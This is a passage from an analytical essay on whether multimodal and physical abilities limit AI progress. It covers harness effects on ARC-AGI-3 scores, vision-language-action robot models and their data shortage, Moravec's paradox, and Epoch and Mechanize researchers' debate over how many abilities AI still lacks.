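The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, about eight times Sol's score. Better context management explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but not most of its improvement over Sol.

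Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain from a harness for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. The harness used no screenshots, so the company was not using the result to sell better vision. But the company reported the result itself, and the foundation cautions against treating self-reported scores as evidence of general progress. A program that replays human moves can score 100% on the public games.

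Astra's method is some evidence for a moderate text-ceiling view. Astra turned each game into a compact code of objects, coordinates and rules, recording, for example, that the player was at (24,20), facing west and carrying nothing. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model can apparently solve spatial problems very efficiently in symbols if it receives the scene in that form. A photograph or an ordinary game screen would first have to be converted into symbols, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that step.

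### Games that a model has not read about

There appears to be no documented case of a model playing a commercial game with unfamiliar rules from start to finish using only the screen. Such a run would combine vision with unfamiliar rules, which the tests above keep separate. FireRed requires vision, but the models already know the game, while the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are given to them as text.

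The nearest case is *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized daily challenge. The game came out after the model's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorized a guide to it.

However, winning one challenge is different from finishing everything in the game, and a sequel is only partly unfamiliar. People have written a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*, and GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten that game by operating the computer. The cards also have written descriptions, so a player can handle much of the game by reading and calculating. In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by moving words, the same model had completed only the first stages.

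*The Brave Wanderer* describes a vision-only test of Claude on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game that came out in January 2026 and should be almost absent from the training data. The story and the route are new, so a remembered walkthrough is of little use. But the battles follow the usual rules, and the player's base is a building from FireRed. Even a complete playthrough would therefore be stronger evidence that a model can find its way around a new world than that it can learn a new kind of game.

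Tamay Besiroglu has proposed testing general ability with an arbitrary unfamiliar game, but a win or a loss alone would not show what limits the model. An experimenter could run the same new game under three conditions: from the screen, with an accurate text version of each frame, and from the screen with better memory. If the text version helped most, the main problem would be visual perception. If better memory helped most, as it did in ARC-AGI-3, neither text reasoning nor multimodal integration would explain the result.

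## Controlling robots and vehicles

The separate-bottleneck view is strongest for physical control. A model that plays a game from the screen chooses among a few keys, and most of the games above pause until it moves. A robot arm has six or seven joints that may need new commands 50 times a second, and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. Pretraining on text and images gives a robot useful knowledge of objects and instructions, but the resulting model can barely act until developers also train it on recordings of movement. A better general model also doesn't reliably make a better controller.

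### From words to movements

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision encoder and language backbone like those described in the first section, then add a way to produce movements. Google's RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA represent each movement as tokens, which the language model generates the same way it generates words. Generating tokens one at a time is slow when a robot needs many commands a second. Many newer systems therefore add a smaller network, called an action expert, that takes the backbone's internal activations as input and produces a short run of movements at once.

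Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a system of this type from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone has 4 billion parameters and its action expert has 860 million. The action expert learns by flow matching, in which a program mixes recorded movements with random noise:

noisy movement = τ × recorded movement + (1 − τ) × noise

τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recording. The network learns which direction to move the noisy version to recover the recording. When the robot is running, the network starts from noise and reaches a usable movement in five steps. Like the diffusion models described earlier, it can produce one good way to pick up a cup instead of averaging several.

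Each output covers 50 time steps, or one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before it switches to a newer output.

The backbone's knowledge helps the robot follow a request such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". A language policy also breaks a broad instruction like "clean the kitchen" into steps like "open the fridge door". But those words don't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, so π0.7 can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These pictures improved its performance on complicated instructions, so text alone was evidently not the best way to instruct the action expert.

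### Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar objects

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it instructions of three to six steps. It did much better than the company's earlier models. This single general model also made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes, all tasks in its training data, about as well as separate models that the company had trained for each task. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms handling laundry. It did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling them.

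One demonstration supports a moderate version of the text-ceiling view. π0.7 had no training in loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, so a person talked it through the task step by step. The developers then trained the language policy on those instructions, and the robot did the task by itself. Language was enough to make the robot combine in a new way movements it had already learned, but probably would not have been if the task had required an unfamiliar movement.

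A company ran these tests on its own product, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the training data is too broad for them to easily tell how new a test instruction is.

In *GigaBrain-0.7*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that a humanoid robot using a rival system succeeded 84.2% of the time after training on six tasks, such as pressing a button of a named colour or moving a named utensil, compared with 69.6% for an earlier model. Without task-specific training, the robot could pick up grapes, which were not in its own training data, in a room it had not seen. But its performance fell when the object, room and task all changed at once.

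Commercial practice also suggests that general skill is still limited. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application. Businesses may need fine-tuning only to make the robot reliable enough for paid work, but most customers can use a chatbot without fine-tuning it.

### Changing the model that controls the robot

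If general ability limits robot control, better vision-language models should control robots better. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine such models the same small movement module and trained them on the same robot data. The table shows six of the nine. The Calvin score is the number of tasks, out of five, that the robot completes in a row in the Calvin simulator. The other two scores are success rates, also in simulation.

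| Model | Parameters | Calvin | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

Going from 2 billion to 30 billion parameters brought no consistent gain. Kosmos-2, a small model from 2023, had the best SimplerEnv score of the nine models. Scores on ordinary questions about images predicted performance on Calvin but not on SimplerEnv or Libero. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts, so many of the differences could be due to chance. On Libero, which has 500 attempts per model, the smallest Qwen3-VL model beat the largest by nine points, a gap that is harder to attribute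 to chance.

Pretraining on text and images mattered, since models without it did extremely badly on Calvin and SimplerEnv. General ability therefore seems necessary for control, but beyond some point more of it doesn't help much.

Zhang and colleagues argue that vision is the main bottleneck, not language. When they kept the vision encoder fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 2.82. Keeping the word embeddings fixed made little difference. This isn't a fair comparison, however, because word embeddings only convert words into vectors, and the layers that do the reasoning could still change in both cases.

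In a more convincing experiment, Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real camera images before the main robot training. This extra phase raised the later SimplerEnv score from 27.6% to only 28.0% when the vision encoder stayed fixed throughout, but to 45.7% when the encoder could also change during the extra phase. The original encoder apparently did not pass on details that a robot needs. Practice at answering spatial questions did not fix this. One set of such questions improved a model's answers by 60% on its own test, but none of the seven kinds of practice improved control on Calvin.

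These comparisons replace the whole vision-language model, so they can't isolate the effect of text ability. *AnolisVLA* (2026) comes closer by changing only the backbone, from a transformer to a Mamba network of similar size. The success rate rose from 76.0% to 79.3%, but this comparison tested network design rather than the backbone's text reasoning.

Ye and colleagues compared backbones on real robots. They also compared ways of connecting one backbone to its action expert. In the table, "joint" means the backbone and action expert process information together at every layer.

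| Backbone (size with action expert) | Connection | Clearing a desk | Picking fruit | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2 (3.5 billion) | Joint | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| PaliGemma2 | Final layer only | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| PaliGemma2 | Separate link at each layer | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 (5 billion) | Joint | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (8.5 billion) | Joint | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The backbones also differed in image resolution, and Gemma 4 had an easier version of the desk task. Tasks typically had 10 to 20 attempts, so three successes with shirts against none is weak evidence. Fruit picking fell from 88% to 40% with the same language model, a drop that chance would not often produce. A backbone's knowledge seems to help only as far as the action expert can use it. Similarly, models in the geometry tests could read the facts but failed to use them.

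Prediction also helped when Ye and colleagues added a world model that generates a picture of the next stage of the task and estimates whether the robot is making progress. Success at wrapping a gift rose from 0% to 80%. The robot had already earned 61% partial credit without the world model, so the addition mostly helped it finish the task. LeCun's emphasis on foreseeing consequences looks reasonable here, although the world model was added to a language-based system rather than replacing it.

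### SIMA 2: Gemini in virtual worlds

An agent in a virtual world still has to act, but its developers avoid the expense of physical hardware. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games by viewing the screen and using a simulated keyboard and mouse. The developers started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's model, trained it on recordings of people playing, and then used reinforcement learning.

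Before this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, while Gemini Pro, a much stronger model, completed 7.0%. The trained agent came close to experienced human players on tasks in familiar games. Stronger general reasoning therefore added about four points, while most of the ability came from training on actions. The untrained models may have failed partly because they had trouble writing commands in the required format, though the developers had worked hard on the prompts. These models were also from 2025, and by 2026 general models could finish Pokémon from the screen, but Pokémon doesn't require split-second responses.

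SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, which had no Gemini model. This comparison doesn't isolate Gemini's contribution, because SIMA 2 was also trained differently. A fair test would train a weaker language model with the same recordings and reinforcement learning.

SIMA 2's understanding shows clearer signs of transfer from language. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was entirely in English. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft probably helped.

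Training on actions lowered the model's score by 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions, relative to its original scores. *SIMA 2* calls these losses modest, but almost a fifth of the science score is quite a lot. The developers also traded some capability for speed, choosing Flash-Lite over the more capable Pro because an agent in a moving world can't wait long for an answer. In one arrangement, Pro reasons more slowly in the background and sends instructions to the faster agent.

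### The shortage of robot data

Language models learn from text that people had already written, but few people record their movements in a form that a robot can use. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, described the difference in 2025 as a 100,000-year data gap. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with the 15 trillion tokens and the reading speed used earlier, at about three-quarters of a word per token:

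15 trillion × 0.75 / 250 words per minute ≈ 750 million hours ≈ 86,000 years

GigaBrain-0.7 trained on 37,000 hours of movement data, or about four years. The gap is roughly 20,000-fold.

The size of the gap depends on the units, as it did in the comparison with a child's eyesight. At 50 time steps a second, 37,000 hours contain about 6.7 billion steps, each with several images and joint positions. Comparing steps with tokens reduces the gap to about 2,000-fold. A robot also doesn't need to learn everything from movement, because its backbone can already recognize objects such as fridges.

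Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, then collecting data while they work. 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would need about 26 years to record 750 million hours, and 100,000 would need less than three. It would be difficult to sell that many robots before they have learned from the data.

Others hope to use data from people. GigaBrain's developers started with 3,000 hours of robot recordings and added demonstrations made with hand-held grippers, first-person video of people doing tasks, or both. Each addition improved performance, and using both worked best. The additions also enlarged the dataset, so the results don't show that an hour of human video is as useful as an hour of robot data. Sharing data between robots would help as well. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a model trained on one make of arm succeeded 63.9% of the time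 on that arm and 62.2% on another with an extra joint. The model specified where the gripper should go instead of how each joint should turn, which probably made the transfer easier.

More data improves robots' skill. In the GigaBrain experiments, picking fruit improved fairly smoothly as robot data increased, while folding clothes depended much more sharply on the amount. This sharper dependence could simply come from gradual improvement at every step of folding, though the developers call it a sign of emerging capabilities. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. When p rises from 90% to 98%, success on a two-step task rises from 81% to 96%, while success on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 67%.

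### What driving adds

METR estimates about 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's self-driving system, or one every 20 months, which is far slower than in software, mathematics and science. Rapid progress in text evidently did not carry over to driving at the same speed. A shortage of data and the difficulty of fine movement are probably not the only obstacles, since a car has far fewer controls than a robot hand and carmakers can collect data from vehicles that customers already drive.

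Driving also demands unusual reliability, since a car that fails on 1% of trips is dangerous, while a chatbot that fails on 1% of requests is still useful. Going from one failure in 100 trips to one in 100,000 takes about ten doublings of reliability, or 17 years at 0.6 doublings a year. But a slow rate at one company doesn't establish a limit for everyone. Waymo, which uses laser sensors as well as cameras, already runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its success suggests that specialized engineering can solve much of the problem without general intelligence.

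Some carmakers now use the same technology for cars and robots. The Chinese company XPENG (2026) has announced an architecture for both, with a fast system for immediate responses and a slower vision-language system for planning. Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, argues that "the brain and body must evolve together". The announcement describes the company's strategy and includes no independent test results.

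### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception ..." (quoted in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*). He attributed this to natural selection, which has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract reasoning, so engineers have more to match.

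Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds the condition that being better at an old skill must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's estimate, while describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, roughly 250,000 times as much. He argues that genes therefore can't specify what each connection does, so evolution must have improved the brain's structure and learning methods.

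Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by age 30. Frontier models use more computation than that and far more data. If they are still worse at some skills, the brain must have better algorithms for those skills.

Selection also tends to remove variation, so Erdil uses how much people vary in a skill to guess how far evolution has improved it. AI should match a skill early if, after the same amount of training, the best people are far better at it than the typical person, and late if nearly everyone is about equally good. On this basis he expected research, software engineering and digital art to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

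Erdil's main example is chess. In an Epoch AI podcast with his then colleague Matthew Barnett, he says that computers needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in hardware and software to go from a rating of 1200, a middling club player, to 2800, a world champion. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so a gap that large between players suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. By contrast, Erdil and Barnett suggest, most people can assemble IKEA furniture, and few are vastly better at it than average.

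The chess example is weaker than it looks. Erdil's rule compares people with equal training, but a champion has studied for many thousands of hours more than most club players, so practice could explain much of the 1,600-point gap. The factor of 100,000 also describes improvement in machines, which don't play the way people do. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* instead explains the computers' success by the trillions of precisely organized calculations that chess rewards. That would make chess easy for computers however much human players varied. Nobody has measured how much computing it takes to turn a clumsy robot into a deft one, so there is no equivalent figure for furniture.

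Readers of Erdil's essay also objected that Olympic gymnasts are far better than average at moving. The reply was that evolution optimized walking and running, in which people differ much less, rather than gymnastics. Another objection was that walking only seems easy because adults have forgotten the years they spent learning it. This weakens the idea that physical skill comes easily to people, but nearly everyone still learns to walk during an ordinary childhood.

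Language is a harder case for the rule about variation. Almost everyone learns to speak fluently, so low variation would suggest that language should have been difficult for AI. Erdil can answer that language is recent in evolutionary terms and that text is plentiful, but that answer relies on age and data rather than variation. He also notes that in the 2010s computers matched people at outlining objects in photographs. Vision is ancient and evolution must have optimized it heavily, yet large sets of labelled images were enough for that task. The same might happen with movement if developers could collect enough recordings. Moravec's paradox is therefore a reason to expect physical skills to need more data or better algorithms, but a poor guide to how long getting them will take.

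### Whether robots matter to the forecast

If general capability means only work done on a computer, this evidence need not change a forecast. This is the coverage question from the first section. Erdil and Barnett give an economic reason to include physical work: they expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary tasks across the economy, including physical ones, rather than from a few brilliant artificial scientists.

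A text-ceiling advocate could also argue that AI systems strong in text will solve robotics by doing the research. They already help with parts of it. Gemini set tasks for SIMA 2 in an unfamiliar game and scored videos of its attempts. SIMA 2 improved over several rounds of training on its own experience. In *LaGEA* (2025), vision-language models gave feedback to simulated robot arms, and with every model tested, the arms did better than with a standard learning method without such feedback. XPENG claims that AI agents have made its overall training 10 to 12 times faster.

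How much this speeds up robotics depends on the work that still has to happen in the physical world. If such work takes a share s of a project's time, and AI makes everything else k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

With k = 10, a project that spends half its time on physical work becomes about 1.8 times faster, and one that spends a fifth becomes about 3.6 times faster. Good simulators can reduce the share of physical work, which is one reason virtual agents may improve sooner than robots that handle real cloth.

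Researchers disagree about what that remaining work is. According to 上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026), Danijar Hafner believes that the method for training capable robots already exists and that developers now need data, computing power, scale and refinement. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, considers poor generalization the biggest bottleneck. If Hafner is right, much of the delay comes from collecting data, and an AI that reasons very well in text can only partly shorten it. If robots instead need a learning method that generalizes from much less data, an AI doing research might find one without physically moving anything.

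## How many abilities are missing: the disagreement among Epoch researchers

A forecaster has to decide how many obstacles remain before AI can do most work, and how hard each one is. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu gave an unusually explicit answer, listing multimodality as one of three abilities that AI may still lack. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had worked on forecasting at Epoch AI and had just founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Their colleague Matthew Barnett accepts much of the same reasoning but expects a transformation much sooner. The three researchers disagree more about how far skill in one area carries over to another than about vision.

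### Counting abilities

Besiroglu told Patel that developers had increased the computation in the largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over about a decade. In that time, AI gained roughly three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning abstractly in mathematics and code. That is about one ability for every three orders of magnitude, or one every three years.

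He listed what a system might still need before it could match people at remote work: coherence over very long tasks, agency, and "full multimodal understanding". He thought developers could increase compute by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

If each ability costs three orders of magnitude and n abilities are missing, then:

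computation needed = 3 × n orders of magnitude

On the text-ceiling view, multimodality comes with better text reasoning, so it drops off the list and n falls from three to two.

| Abilities missing | Orders of magnitude needed | Shortfall if three are left | Shortfall if four are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Two | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| One | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the text-ceiling view, the computation needed is therefore a thousand times smaller, but developers would still need 100 to 1,000 times more than they have. Someone who accepts Besiroglu's other numbers can't reach a short timeline just by assuming that vision is easy.

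The limit is on rapid growth, however, and computing power would keep growing more slowly afterwards. Removing one ability from the list saves:

years saved = 3 / (orders of magnitude added per year)

Increasing computation by three orders of magnitude would take three years at the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year, or ten years if computation only doubled each year (0.3 orders of magnitude). The dispute about vision therefore affects the date more if the missing abilities arrive after the rapid growth ends.

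Counting software progress increases the computation available in the future, but presumably also the estimate of how much each ability requires. In their Epoch podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed the idea, which Erdil attributed to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that software progress is equivalent to another fourfold increase in computation every year. Ten years of that would add six orders of magnitude, apparently enough to cover even the largest shortfall in the table. But if software improved at the same rate during the past decade, the three abilities already gained took 9 + 6 = 15 orders of magnitude, or five each.

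On that accounting, the next decade would supply nine or ten orders of magnitude. Gaining two missing abilities would take ten, and gaining three would take fifteen. So whether AI gains everything on the list within a decade could depend on whether the text-ceiling view is right. Erdil doubts that software progress simply adds to computation in this way, partly because researchers need computation for the experiments that lead to better software.

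### Whether abilities arrive one at a time

Three examples are a weak basis for a rate, and the rate depends on how one groups them. Besiroglu measures computation from AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in photographs, but he doesn't list image recognition among the abilities gained. Including it would make four abilities over nine orders of magnitude, or one per 2.25 orders. At that rate, four more orders would add nearly two abilities. He also counts mathematics and coding together as roughly one ability, but long coherence and agency as two.

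The bigger assumption is that the abilities wait in a queue. If more computation improves all of them at once, the total needed is the largest single cost instead of the sum:

one at a time: 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 orders of magnitude

all at once: the largest of 3, 3 and 3 = 3 orders of magnitude

Besiroglu's three or four remaining orders of magnitude of compute would then be enough for all three abilities. The text-ceiling view would also no longer matter for the date, because achieving multimodality with no extra compute would save no time unless it were the ability that needed the most.

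The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Language, coding and mathematical reasoning improved in the same family of models, and computer use improved rapidly while written work was still improving. Abilities may also arrive too gradually to count. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) questions evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If abilities improve gradually, the date of an "unlock" depends on the threshold the forecaster chooses, and several abilities can be partway to their thresholds at the same time.

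Some missing abilities may also share a cause. A model that forgets its earlier steps will seem to lack both coherence and agency, and better memory would improve both. Erdil thinks the two abilities are separate, because models also make foolish choices in tasks too short for memory to matter.

### Three forecasts and the argument about transfer

Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045. Besiroglu suggested moving that date earlier by five years or by 20%, either of which gives about 2040. Erdil is very uncertain about his estimate. In the Epoch podcast, he gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by the end of the decade.

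Barnett forecast a different milestone. He expected the capabilities needed for explosive economic growth in 10 to 15 years, or perhaps sooner. Both men also forecast when the economy would grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett said 10 to 15 years and Erdil said about 35.

Barnett's count was much like Besiroglu's. He argued that AI had learned games, language and then mathematical reasoning within about ten years, so if only two or three abilities remained, such as agency and then multimodality or robotics, the current increase in computation might be enough to add them. Erdil replied that the earlier gains had taken nine orders of magnitude more computation, and that developers would add only a little more than three by 2030. He expected one more major ability by then, and thought it more likely to be multimodality or handling long contexts than agency.

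Erdil also distrusts such lists because each advance tends to reveal another obstacle. LeCun used to ask what would happen if someone moved one object resting on another. Models got much better at such questions, but this did not transform the economy, so that kind of common sense was evidently not the decisive bottleneck. Barnett answered that several abilities may be useful only in combination. If so, the small economic effect of the abilities models have gained so far is poor evidence of how many they still lack.

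Removing multimodality would shorten Barnett's list of missing abilities to one or two. But he doesn't think most of the value lies in vision. He argued that a model that stays coherent over a long task would be enormously useful even without multimodality, because most jobs depend on accumulated context. Erdil agreed that such a model could be worth trillions of dollars a year, though he didn't expect it to produce explosive growth by itself.

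They disagree most about transfer. Barnett had not expected training on web text to produce a system that could follow a complicated, unfamiliar conversation. Since it did, he expects modest amounts of further training to fix many of the remaining weaknesses. Erdil thinks transfer is narrower. As far as he knew, models trained to combine known results into proofs had not proposed a single new mathematical definition that interested a mathematician.

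His best examples are two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who studies the limitations of language models. In one, a model can open numbered files to look for a password. It is told that all the files except one are empty, and that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is too. The password must be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. In the other puzzle, opening a file costs $1 and the password, which is in one of ten files, is worth $3. A search costs about $5 on average, so the best choice is not to play, but models usually did.

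These puzzles are short and entirely in text, so neither poor vision nor poor memory can explain the failures. The failures suggest that skill at written reasoning does not always carry over to acting, even through text. That is a problem for the text-ceiling view, but it does not support the idea that vision is the missing ability.

Erdil nonetheless thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens showing models making and following plans could turn existing models into competent agents, but nobody had such data. Barnett suggested recording people at work until models succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to take over.

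Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, proposed much the same plan: begin with data from human professionals, then train models in richer and more varied simulated workplaces. They compared training with so little of this material to training GPT-4 on the text available in 1980. The weaknesses they listed were unreliability, poor performance over long contexts and narrow agency. They did not include multimodality, but said the list was incomplete.

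Mechanize works on these training environments, so it benefits if people accept this diagnosis. The diagnosis is still plausible, since practice on similar tasks probably explains much of the recent progress in computer use. But if data is the main obstacle, orders of magnitude of computation are the wrong unit for counting abilities. A company that could collect or create the right examples could add an ability without a thousandfold increase in computation.

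Events in 2025 mostly supported Erdil's view on transfer. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, models trained to reason became much better at mathematics, logic and coding but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organize an event. One senior employee of an AI company had considered such transfer a possible route to very rapid progress, so he lengthened his timeline. By January 2026, many people thought models were becoming more autonomous, citing Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Those products don't show whether the improvement came from transfer or from direct training on similar work.

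### "Unhobbling"

Patel described to Besiroglu and Erdil a more optimistic view, which he attributed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In this view, language models are already small general intelligences, but developers hold them back by training them mostly on text, giving them no experience of an office's email or chat system, and providing only a few minutes' worth of context about a job. Removing such handicaps, or "unhobbling" the model, should be much easier than creating a new ability.

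Patel pointed out that turning a language model into ChatGPT took only about 1% more computation, and that training models to reason had also taken a small fraction of the total. He asked why computer use should be different.

Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks simple only in hindsight. A researcher who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have lacked the chips, the trillions of tokens of data and the methods for running large models quickly. He expected agency to look simple too, a few years after someone achieved it. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, had once looked like the basis for a broader intelligence, but attempts to extend the approach to mathematics did not work very well.

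Both sides can accept the 1% figure and still disagree about whether the other 99% of the computation already provides what the next ability needs. The answer seems to differ between abilities. The jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score from better context management is a clear case of unhobbling. Robot control is closer to a missing ability, since general models can barely control a robot before they train on recordings of movement. Vision falls in between, since extra training with images has narrowed the gap with text in some models but not closed it.

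Even an ability that needs little training may be expensive to use. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) predicted that AI would become slower and more expensive as people used it for agentic, multimodal and long-context work. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at the kind of research that OpenAI's Deep Research does.

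The costs in OSWorld 2.0 support him. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per task and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost:

$72.40 / 0.206 ≈ $351

A typical task takes a person 1.6 hours, so replacing an hour of human work costs about $220. This figure leaves out the value of partly finished tasks, and prices may fall quickly. But it shows that a model can gain an ability well before it becomes a cheap substitute for a worker.

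Erdil's date of about 2045 comes partly from this concern about cost and doesn't depend on counting abilities. He assumes that AI will initially need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces. If the price of computation keeps falling at the present rate for 20 years and the world then spends $10 trillion a year on it, data centres could perform about 10²⁶ operations a second:

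3 × 10²⁰ operations per dollar × 10¹³ dollars / 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²⁶

Erdil estimates that all human brains together perform about a tenth as many. A better vision encoder would hardly affect this calculation unless it also reduced the computation the work requires.

He also extrapolated Nvidia's revenue. If it kept growing at its recent rate, in seven or eight years it would reach roughly $20 trillion a year, which is his estimate of what remote workers earn. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at about 30%.

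### Letting automated researchers solve the rest

Some forecasters don't need to decide how many abilities are missing, because they expect AI to supply the missing ones itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, predicts when AI companies will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

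The original version of the model based this date on METR's time horizons for coding, as AI Futures Project explained in a later update. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecast then continues to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI's score on diagrams or videos doesn't affect when coding becomes automated, but superintelligence by this definition would require skill at both.

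METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its parameters cover labour, computation and how readily better AI turns into automated research, with none for vision. One parameter, v, sets how much software must improve for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to automating 73%:

improvement needed = e^(1/v)

METR assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so software has to become between 4.5 and 67 times better. At the model's starting rate of fivefold improvement a year, this step takes between 11 months and 2.6 years. It would take less time if the automated research sped up software progress. METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses, and the estimate for this step alone varies about threefold depending on the value chosen.

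If automated researchers can work on vision, there are two ways for vision to catch up with text:

date vision catches up = the earlier of (date from ordinary progress) and (date research is automated + time automated researchers need)

Suppose that ordinary progress would solve vision in 2040, but text-based systems automate AI research in 2030 and then take three years to solve it, in 2033. A two-year delay in automating research would delay vision by two years, while a two-year delay in ordinary work on vision would make no difference. Progress in text reasoning would then determine when vision was solved, even if every model before 2033 had poor vision and better text reasoning never directly improved it. A forecaster who tracked only text could therefore get the date right even if the separate-bottleneck view were right about how models work.

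This is more plausible for vision than for some other abilities. Much of the work of improving an image model is writing code, running experiments and reading results, which can be done largely in text. An AI researcher with poor sight would struggle to inspect individual images, but it could still measure whether a new encoder made fewer mistakes. Agency and coherence over long tasks are different, because the researcher needs them before it can run a project.

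Erdil raises two objections to the whole approach. Real research is messy and takes much more than writing code, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. Progress in AI software also depends on large experiments, and many important improvements work only at large scale, so millions of automated researchers could run out of the computing power they need to test their ideas. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in AI software would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in computing hardware.

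The objection about messy work has held up better than many others from 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it include simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. But the very rapid short-term progress it expects is on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check.

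Erdil and colleagues go further and suggest that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs to be partly automated and among the last to be fully automated. AI would soon write most of the code, but replacing the last engineer would require almost every skill a person uses at a computer. If they are right, fully automating coding would already require some of the abilities that automated researchers were supposed to provide, so the shortcut would save much less time.

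### How the stated tests turned out

In April 2025, Erdil told Patel that computer-using models could not properly book a flight, the easiest test, but probably would be able to by the end of the year. The 80,000 Hours account shows that general reasoning ability did not produce this ability. Models have since scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks take roughly as long as booking a flight, so they can very probably book ordinary flights by now. This is weak evidence about whether they met his deadline.

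Erdil had said that passing this test would mean little, because hardly anyone's whole job is to book flights. Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer is made up of similar tasks. Erdil answered that all human activity is likewise made up of simple movements, and combining them is the difficult part. The low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks support Erdil here.

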